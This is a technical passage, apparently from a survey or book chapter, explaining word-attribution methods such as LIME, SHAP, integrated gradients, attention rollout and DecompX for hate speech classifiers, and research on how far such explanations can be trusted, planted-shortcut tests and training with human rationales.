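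### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

A developer who has the model's parameters can compute its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each number in a token's vector changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens. Gradient times input multiplies each of a token's 768 numbers by its gradient and adds up the products:

score_t = e_t · ∂f/∂e_t

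where e_t is the token's vector. The score is the rate at which the output would change if someone scaled that vector up slightly. This is a question about a tiny change to a word that stays in the post, so the answer can differ a lot from the effect of deleting it.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function of a single number, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though the output depends only on x. The same can happen inside a classifier. If a unit that responds to insults has already reached its maximum, small changes to the insult don't change the unit's output, so the word that activated the unit gets no credit through that unit.

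Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from there to the real input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). Like SHAP scores, integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. For a text, the software computes an attribution for each of a token's 768 numbers and adds the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that approximating the integral with 20 to 300 steps usually brings the sum within 5 percent of the exact total.

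The scores depend on the baseline, which is awkward to choose. For text they recommend vectors of zeros, because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, but they concede that this input does not correspond to any real text. They also advise checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero. If a hate speech classifier gives the baseline 0.30, the scores for a post at 0.90 add up to 0.60 and explain only the rise from 0.30.

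Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even on a simple function with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each number, because neither raises the output without the other. A classifier that labels a post hateful only when it contains both a group and an insult might behave a little like this. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective", and I see no way for a moderator to settle it.

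Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. They prove uniqueness again under four different sets of conditions, leaving developers to decide which ones matter.

### Attention weights, rollout and DecompX

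Attention weights cost nothing extra, since the model computes them anyway. The usual score for a token is the weight that the classification token puts on it, either averaged over the heads or taken from the head where it is highest. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compare this with other methods on a classifier small enough to analyse exactly, with a single attention layer. With one head, its output is

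f = Σ_t α_t (w · v_t)

where α_t is the attention weight of token t, v_t is its value vector and w holds the weights of the final layer. An attention score reports α_t and ignores the rest. Suppose "vermin" has an attention weight of 0.5 and w · v is 2, while "not" has a weight of 0.2 and w · v is −3. "Vermin" then adds 1.0 to the output and "not" subtracts 0.6, but their attention scores are 0.5 and 0.2, as if both counted in favour of the label.

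For the same model, Lopardo and colleagues show that LIME's score is approximately proportional to α_t (w · v_t) minus the same quantity for the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. LIME therefore reflects the sign and the final layer, as gradients do. The proof covers only one layer and long texts, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that it may not carry over directly to deeper models.

In deeper models, each layer mixes the tokens further. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixed information back to the input. For each layer, rollout averages the attention weights over the heads and mixes them half and half with the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection:

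A = 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × identity

Rollout then multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. If the classification token puts a weight of 0.6 on "leave" in the second layer, and "leave" puts 0.8 on "vermin" in the first, the halved weights are 0.3 and 0.4. This path contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the score for "vermin", and rollout adds the contributions from all such paths.

Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the final layer. *AtMan* (2023) points out that it disregards the model's output, so "vermin" gets the same score whether the question is why the post is hateful or why it is not normal. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's vectors change.

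*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits each token's vector into one part for every input token and carries the parts through the network separately, as vectors. Attention and residual connections only multiply and add, so they can be applied to each part separately. The feed-forward networks are harder because they contain a curved function, which DecompX replaces with a straight line from zero through the point on the curve for the model's actual input. If "vermin" contributes 3 and "they" contributes −1, the input is 2 and BERT's function returns about 1.95. The line's slope is 0.977, so the parts become 2.93 and −0.98, which still add up to 1.95. DecompX also divides the constants in each layer among the parts.

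At the end it passes the parts through the final layer, which gives every token a positive or negative share of each label's score. In the eight-token example, the tokens would get three sets of shares, adding up to the scores of 3.0 for hateful, 0.4 for offensive and −0.4 for normal. Modarressi and colleagues found that earlier methods that left out the final layer highlighted words that mattered for a label other than the predicted one. The shares always add up to the label's score, but the individual shares may not be exact, because the straight line is only one possible way to divide the curve's output.

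### Cost, access and word pieces

| Method | What a score estimates | Access needed | Main cost per post | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Average effect of a word's presence in cut-down posts | Probabilities | 5,000 runs by default | Words |
| SHAP | Average change when the word joins the others, over all orders | Probabilities | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer with sampling | Words or tokens |
| Gradient times input | Effect of slightly scaling up the token's vector | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Tokens |
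| Integrated gradients | Share of the rise from the baseline to the post | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient steps | Tokens |
| Attention rollout | Attention passed on from the token through the layers | Attention weights | One run and some matrix products | Tokens |
| DecompX | Share of a label's score | All parameters and vectors | One run that carries a separate part for each token | Tokens |

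An outside auditor who can only submit posts and read the probabilities has to use LIME or SHAP. The thousands of runs these methods need are manageable for BERT and a short post. For large language models, *AtMan* estimates that they need several hundred thousand runs and considers them impractical.

Tokenizers often split rare or deliberately misspelled words into pieces, so the difference between words and tokens matters more for slurs than for ordinary vocabulary. Qureshi and colleagues compared highlights on hate speech that mixes languages and found that the gradient methods and attention often highlighted fragments of words, whereas LIME scored whole words and often missed parts of compound slurs. The gradient methods also agreed more with one another than with LIME. A developer can add up the integrated gradients of a word's pieces because the scores are shares of one total, but attention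 weights don't add up to a total in units of probability.

Scores from different explanation methods are not on a common scale. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) apply integrated gradients and SHAP to HateXplain in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* and treat the two methods as complementary. They note that the methods can rank models in the same order but give different absolute values for agreement with human rationales.

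### Explaining a toxicity classifier's mistakes

In an early example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME's word scores to examine their classifier, which sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. The scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, 99 percent of them in the "Atheism" class. Accuracy alone would not have exposed this shortcut, because the test messages had the same headers.

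Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for similar patterns in content moderation. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 20,000 comments from news sites, then used SHAP and integrated gradients to examine its predictions on 4,000 others. The accuracy was 0.94, but a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would have reached 0.92. The model flagged 118 harmless comments, which made up 38 percent of its flags, and missed 120 toxic comments, or 38 percent of the toxic ones.

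SHAP scores were concentrated on a few explicit words, which made sense when the comment was an open insult. In the false positives, the scores often highlighted one charged word or political term, as in a sarcastic remark that "Lady" Hillary enjoys looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". In the false negatives, where the toxicity was indirect, the scores were weak and spread out. A moderator could use this difference to pick out flags that rest on one word and give them a second look, although a single slur can be a good reason to remove a post.

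Integrated gradients spreads the scores over more words, and Dhara and Sheth take this to mean that it captures more of the context. Their own example makes me doubtful. In a comment that the model classified as harmless with a probability of 0.997, the highest-scoring words included "away", "war", "to" and "http".

 

Scattered scores could equally reflect context or noise. Dhara and Sheth compared selected cases by eye and did not measure faithfulness, so their study does not show which.

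### Enough to trigger a label, or needed for it

A high score for a word can mean that the label would change without it, or that the word would produce the label in almost any text. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measure the two separately. In their example, "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should need the word "women", since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But "women" should not be enough to trigger the label, since most posts that mention women are harmless.

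SHAP can give a word the same score whether the word is sufficient or necessary for a label. For example, one classifier might flag any post containing either "Muslims" or "disgust", while another flags only posts containing both. For a post with both words, each classifier's output rises from 0 to 1, and SHAP gives each word 0.5 in both cases. But the first classifier would also flag "Muslims are celebrating Eid today", because "Muslims" is sufficient to trigger its label. The word isn't necessary in the post with both words, because "disgust" would trigger that label anyway.

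To estimate necessity, Balkır and colleagues replace the word, sometimes together with others, and count how often the prediction changes. To estimate sufficiency, they keep the word, replace others and measure how far the hateful prediction persists. This sufficiency score describes a word, and a high value for an identity term is a warning, unlike the sufficiency score for highlights, where lower is better. A language model fills each gap with up to seven tokens, so the classifier's input is closer to ordinary text than a fragment would be. They trained this model only on harmless posts because it might otherwise write something hateful around "women", and the resulting prediction would be wrongly attributed to that word.

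Balkır and colleagues tested six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with either hate or general abuse labels. They computed the necessity and sufficiency scores on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences built from templates. They then checked how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups. The table gives some of the results for "Muslims". The classifiers are named after their datasets' lead authors.

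| Classifier | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abuse labels | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse labels | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Davidson, hate labels | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |

SHAP gives the first two classifiers nearly the same score, although one flags harmless sentences about Muslims more than three times as often as the other. Their sufficiency scores differ clearly. LIME's score for the third classifier is close to zero despite its 78 percent error rate. The Founta classifier with hate labels flags 2 percent of the harmless sentences about women and 78 percent of those about Muslims, and sufficiency is likewise higher for "Muslims" (0.81) than for "women" (0.29).

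Low necessity suggests a different mistake, in which the classifier's output depends on hostile wording and depends little on the target. The Founta classifier with abuse labels had the lowest necessity for both groups, and it flagged 37 percent of the sentences that abuse objects, such as complaints about cauliflower.

These results are good evidence that scoring each word with two numbers instead of one can help reveal bias. However, they are based on six classifiers, two groups and sentences made from templates, and the match is not perfect. For "women", the classifier with the highest sufficiency (0.71) flagged 36 percent of the harmless sentences, while another with 0.64 flagged 42 percent. Balkır and colleagues also found that the generated text was of mixed quality, and worse when there were more gaps to fill.

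### Negation, irony and combinations of words

Necessity and sufficiency are still scores for single words, and they do not show how one word changes the meaning of another. Suppose a classifier gives the post "not vermin" a score of 0.3, with 0.9 for "vermin" alone, 0.1 for "not" alone and 0.1 with neither word. The SHAP scores are 0.5 for "vermin" and −0.3 for "not". The classifier has learned something about negation, since "not" has no effect on its own but cancels most of the effect of "vermin". A classifier that subtracted 0.3 for "not" anywhere in a post would give the word the same SHAP score. Distinguishing the two classifiers requires the four separate outputs, which the explanation does not include.

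*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) found a similar ambiguity in a classifier that detects biased language in the news. SHAP gave "illegal" a positive score both in sentences the classifier correctly called biased (0.35) and in sentences it wrongly called biased (0.14). Whether the word was a good reason to call a sentence biased depended on the rest of the sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network applies to them.

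Irony is even harder to explain with highlights, because there may be no word that conveys it. In the sarcastic comment about Hillary, a highlight can show which words pushed the classifier towards "toxic", but not whether the classifier detected the sarcasm and labelled it toxic, or missed it and reacted to the vocabulary. A developer could test this by removing the sarcasm, keeping the charged words, and comparing the probabilities for the two versions.

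## How far a post-hoc explanation can be trusted

If a tool highlights "vermin" in a post that a classifier has labelled hateful, most readers will conclude that the word caused the label. That conclusion would be fairly safe if three assumptions held, but researchers have tested them and none holds in general. The first is that different tools highlight the same words. The second is that the tools reliably find what a model relies on in tests where researchers already know the answer. The third, which matters only when the highlights are attention weights, is that the label depends on the words with the most attention.

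### Disagreement between methods

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four explanation methods to one BERT prediction about a film review that contained the name "Eastwood". A gradient method gave the name the highest score of any word, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier judged films by their actors could not have confirmed or ruled this out from these scores.

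Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work, and 21 had often seen this happen. The data scientists judged disagreement by the top features, their order and their signs, not by the sizes of the scores. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both.

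On text, they compared six methods on a recurrent network that sorted news items into four topics with 91 percent accuracy. They looked at each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average item. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so two methods typically put about one word or none in the same position. This measure is strict. If two rankings are identical except that one has an extra word at the top, feature agreement (the share of top words in common) is 10/11 but rank agreement is 0. Rank correlation over all the words, a less strict measure, was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods but only 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP. The gradient methods agreed better with one another.

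LIME agreed most with the other methods in these tests, but *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that LIME always had lower agreement with the other methods on models that summarise news. So a developer can't assume that methods that agree on one task will agree on another. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) still treats divergence between families of methods as something to measure again for each application.

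Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't show that any particular one is wrong, because they measure different things. If a classifier's response to insults has already reached its maximum, "vermin" can correctly get a low score from gradient times input and a high score from LIME. "The words that mattered" is therefore too vague a description of a highlight, because which words matter depends on what the method measures.

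In practice, people rarely choose an explanation method according to the question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a prediction that a defendant would reoffend. When the explanations conflicted, participants' reasons for choosing one included the method's theory or publication date (33 percent) and a match with their own intuition (32 percent). Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, about a third had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

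Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the training objective, so developers can increase or decrease it. Two methods that agree after such training may both be right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of this than it would be without that training.

### The attention debate

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction, they should roughly match other measures of word importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks, an older design than BERT. These networks read a text in both directions and then use a single attention layer to combine the resulting vectors.

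Jain and Wallace found that attention weights only weakly matched other measures of word importance. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out deletion. On newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball, all the averages were below 0.15. Gradients and deletion generally correlated more strongly with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the weak match comes from the mixing of information between words, which also makes BERT's attention weights hard to interpret.

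Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative review, the model's attention was mostly on "waste". They found other weights that put the attention on "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap of either is misleading. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few telling words identify the patients who have it. For those patients, changing the attention did change the prediction.

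Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. A model computes its attention with trained parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output. Their success is not surprising, and it doesn't show that any trained model would attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may be one of several explanations, so finding a second does not make the first false.

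"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention by fixing the attention weights so that every word counted equally. On two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains the models' predictions. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next they trained complete models to give nearly the same predictions as the originals while attending to different words. This worked, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's examples. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69.

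Finally, they tested whether the two kinds of attention were equally informative by using each as fixed weights in a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the original model's attention and 0.700 with attention from a model trained to attend differently. The pattern was similar on two other datasets, but the two kinds of attention did equally well on a fourth, which concerns types of anaemia.

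Both sides were therefore partly right. Ordinary attention weights contain information about which words indicate the label, and Jain and Wallace's heatmaps made the weights look more arbitrary than they are. But a model can make almost the same predictions with very different attention, so the weights alone don't show what a prediction depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can serve as a plausible explanation, but that their results should caution anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. Their experiment is also a reason to be wary of explanation losses on attention, because it shows that training can change the weights a lot while hardly changing the predictions.

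The 2019 experiments did not include BERT. For transformers, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention and Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effects of tokens. This finding comes only from a preliminary look at selected sentences. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that developers who want to know which input words mattered should use methods designed to find them. Testing whether those methods succeed requires a model whose reasons the researcher already knows.

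### Planted shortcuts in text

Bastings and colleagues built such models by planting shortcuts in the training data. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each set by a fifth with new examples, which they made by inserting invented tokens into existing texts and setting the label according to the tokens.

They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model had to learn the combination.

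They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, these models were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance. The inserted tokens must therefore be the most important words in those texts, and a good attribution method should rank them first. Precision is the share of the top one or two places that these tokens occupy. The table gives the precision for toxicity. "Gradient length" is the length of each token's gradient vector, not multiplied by the token's own vector. "LSTM" is a recurrent network.

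| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

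The simplest method is the best for BERT, and it was nearly as good on the film reviews, where its lowest precision was 0.87. It is the worst for the LSTM, where a developer would have had to read down to the 26th word of its ranking, on average, to find both tokens of the shortcut in context. LIME is the only method in the table that found the single token every time in both models, but it often missed part of a two-token shortcut. A method that passes an easy test on one model can therefore fail a slightly harder test, or the same test on another model.

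Settings also affect precision. The integrated gradients in the table use a placeholder token as the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for text, precision on the single token in BERT falls from 0.69 to 0.41. Gradient length is never negative, so it can show that a word mattered but not whether it counted for or against the label.

These shortcuts were artificial tokens that determined the label completely, which real shortcuts rarely do. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural shortcut in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, an early large language model, to classify film reviews, and inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. Changing only 0.3 percent of the training reviews was enough for the model to learn the shortcut. Average accuracy on positive test reviews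 fell from 84 to 54 percent when the name from the negative reviews replaced the original actor's.

Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the scores for the planted names with those for random names. LIME and a new method both separated the two better than integrated gradients did. The new method finds the attention heads that push the output towards a label and traces their contributions back to individual tokens. With these heads switched off, a misleading name reduced accuracy by 6 points on average, down from 30. This is better evidence that the heads produced the effect than a high score alone. The new method needs one run of the model, while the study's version of LIME needed 3,000.

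### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers knew which token to look for, but developers often don't. Developers might think to check whether a hate speech classifier relies on "Muslim", but not whether it relies on a spelling habit that is more common on Gab than on Twitter.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with image classifiers. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as defective if adding the planted feature to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 percent. They compared attributions using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above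 0.75 is high.

When the image contained the tag, the attributions did point to it. For defective models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, the attributions' similarity to a perfect highlight of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But for normal models, which ignored the tag, it was still 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound model. No method reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

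Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a developer who has only images without the tag. They compared the attributions from defective and normal models on these images and concluded that the methods did not reveal the defect. Their results are less clear than that, because for three of the four methods the similarity on the hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the two models' attributions did look different. However, a developer usually has no normal model for comparison and would not know what the difference meant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively.

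The accompanying study of 200 people is more direct evidence about users. Participants saw a dog breed classifier's predictions, with one of three kinds of explanation or none, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. Those who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the defective model a median of 3 with every kind of explanation, and 4 without any. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, the median was still 3 with an attribution method, and fell to 2 only with a method that tests the model's dependence on a concept the user names in advance.

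These numbers don't apply directly to text, because readers can recognise an odd word more easily than a slight blur, and a word has clear boundaries. But text also has invisible shortcuts, such as the length of a post or the order of its words, which are hard to show with highlights.

### A limit on SHAP and integrated gradients

Some of these failures would remain even with better software. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their users often see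 as a reason to trust them.

Suppose a user wants to know what the output does when one feature changes a little, and is choosing between two possibilities, such as rising and falling. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first possibility when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly switching to the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that, for any rule the user might follow,

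specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Two models with a single feature show why. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs the feature itself, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.2 when the feature reaches 0.8, then falls to 1 at the input. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But increasing the feature slightly from the input raises model A's output and lowers model B's. The general proof works the same way. Whatever the model does near the input, one can change its behaviour further away to give the feature any score.

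The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

For text, the first assumption limits the theorem to small changes in a token's vector, but moderators usually want to know what would happen without the word. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their result only to discrete features with more than a few values, which excludes a word's presence or absence because that has only two. The same kind of ambiguity still exists for words, since SHAP can give "Muslims" the same score whether or not deleting it would change the label.

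The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanations of trained models may be more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the explanations to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. None of the tests used text, so how often the problem arises in a hate speech classifier is unknown.

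Explanations can be unreliable when features are correlated, even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking all of them) at once. For example, if two slurs nearly always occur together, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying on the first slur and the other on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them.

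### Testing the suspicion directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem leaves several options open. Plain gradients are not complete, and they correctly identify the effect of a sufficiently small change. All the usual methods work on linear models. Users can also skip the attribution, define the question precisely and run the model on altered inputs. For a single feature, if n random changes of size up to δ are tried and an effect of at least ε is worth detecting, this test never raises a false alarm, and

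sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 0.92. The cost grows quickly when features have to change together, and ten of them need roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 0.90.

A moderator can check whether a post would still count as hateful without "vermin" by deleting the word and running the classifier once, but the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data. Replacing the word with natural alternatives, as Balkır and colleagues did, takes more runs but reduces that problem. Direct tests like these also give some protection against deliberate deception, since someone can train a model so that its attributions look harmless.

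Attributions can help people decide what to test. For hate speech, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that explanations based on the input words were effective at identifying individual biased predictions but unreliable for choosing the fairer of several models. A highlight on "Muslim" in a harmless post is a good reason to test many such posts, and the test result is a better basis for choosing a model than the highlight.

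*UNMASK* (2026) searches the training data for suspicious patterns and then removes each pattern from texts to see whether the prediction changes. In a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the strongest pattern was that the sentences shared more than two words. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of "follows" by an average of 15 points. Single-word scores would not have revealed this shortcut, because no particular word is responsible. Of the ten patterns tested, six affected both BERT and RoBERTa and three more affected only BERT, so a developer who switches models has to run the tests again.

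## Training objectives with an explanation term

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on the word "Muslim" can change the classifier by retraining it with an objective that includes human rationales as well as labels. This idea is older than BERT. In its earliest form, any change a rationale made to the explanation also changed the decision.

### From contrast examples to a joint loss

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews and a support vector machine. This classifier gives every word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text. One of the researchers marked the phrases that justified the label in 1,800 reviews, between eight and nine phrases per review on average. For each marked phrase, the team made a copy of the review without it, which they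 called a contrast example. A support vector machine already tries to give each positive review x a score of at least 1. Zaidan and colleagues added a requirement for each copy v:

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

Here w is the vector of word weights and μ is a margin. The left side is proportional to the total weight of the words removed with the phrase, so training has to raise those weights, which also decide the label. For negative reviews, the signs reverse. The classifier may miss a requirement, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

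With 1,600 training reviews, marking phrases in all of them raised accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, and marking phrases in only half raised it to 91.7 percent. Marking phrases roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four timed annotators. The unmarked text was also useful, since a classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed.

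Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, replaced the contrast examples with a probability for the marks. For each review, training tries to make this product large:

p(label | text, θ) × p(marks | text, label, θ, φ)

θ holds the classifier's weights, and φ describes the annotator's habits, such as a preference for highlighting whole phrases. Zaidan and Eisner call it crucial that the probability of the marks depends on θ. Training then has a reason to adjust the classifier until its weights account for the marks, even if it fits the labels slightly less well. They also decided against letting φ record which particular words, such as "great", people tend to mark. With that information, the model could predict the marks without any change to θ.

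Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of two losses. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, give the general form that researchers now use for BERT and similar models:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The parameter λ sets the weight of the explanation loss. Suppose an annotator marked the first two words of the invented post "filthy vermin live here". If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the classification loss is 0.11. If the explanation loss, the distance between the classifier's attention and the target, is 0.30 and λ is 1, the total loss is 0.41. Training can lower the total by raising the probability, moving the attention closer to the target, or both. Training posts without a rationale usually contribute only their classification loss, and the finished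 model needs no rationale to label a new post.

Training the support vector machine to match the marks changed the weights that decide the label. In BERT, training can change some parameters to shift the attention and others to cancel the effect of that shift on the label. How easily this can happen depends on which attribution the developer trains to match the marks.

### Choosing the guided attribution

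Training adjusts each parameter according to how the loss would change if the parameter moved slightly, so an attribution used in the loss must be differentiable. The loss therefore has to use the attribution scores themselves rather than a list of the top five words, which usually stays the same when a parameter changes slightly.

The scores also have to be quick to compute, because training recomputes them for every post on every pass through the data. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) timed one LIME explanation of a newsgroup message at 2.59 seconds on a laptop, and one gradient explanation at about 0.0005 seconds. At those speeds, a pass over 15,000 posts would take almost 11 hours with LIME and about 8 seconds with gradients. Gradients and attention are the usual choices, although Qureshi and colleagues did use LIME in a training loss.

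Ross and colleagues penalise the gradients of inputs that people consider irrelevant:

explanation loss = Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

x_d is one number in the input and p_k is the probability of label k. A_d is 1 if the input is irrelevant and 0 if it is not, so relevant inputs add nothing to the loss. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant inputs. Those gradients should often be small when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be.

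One test used pictures of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary small network learned to rely on the shade and had a test accuracy of 55 percent. With a penalty on the gradients in the square, accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the level the same network reached on normal digit pictures.

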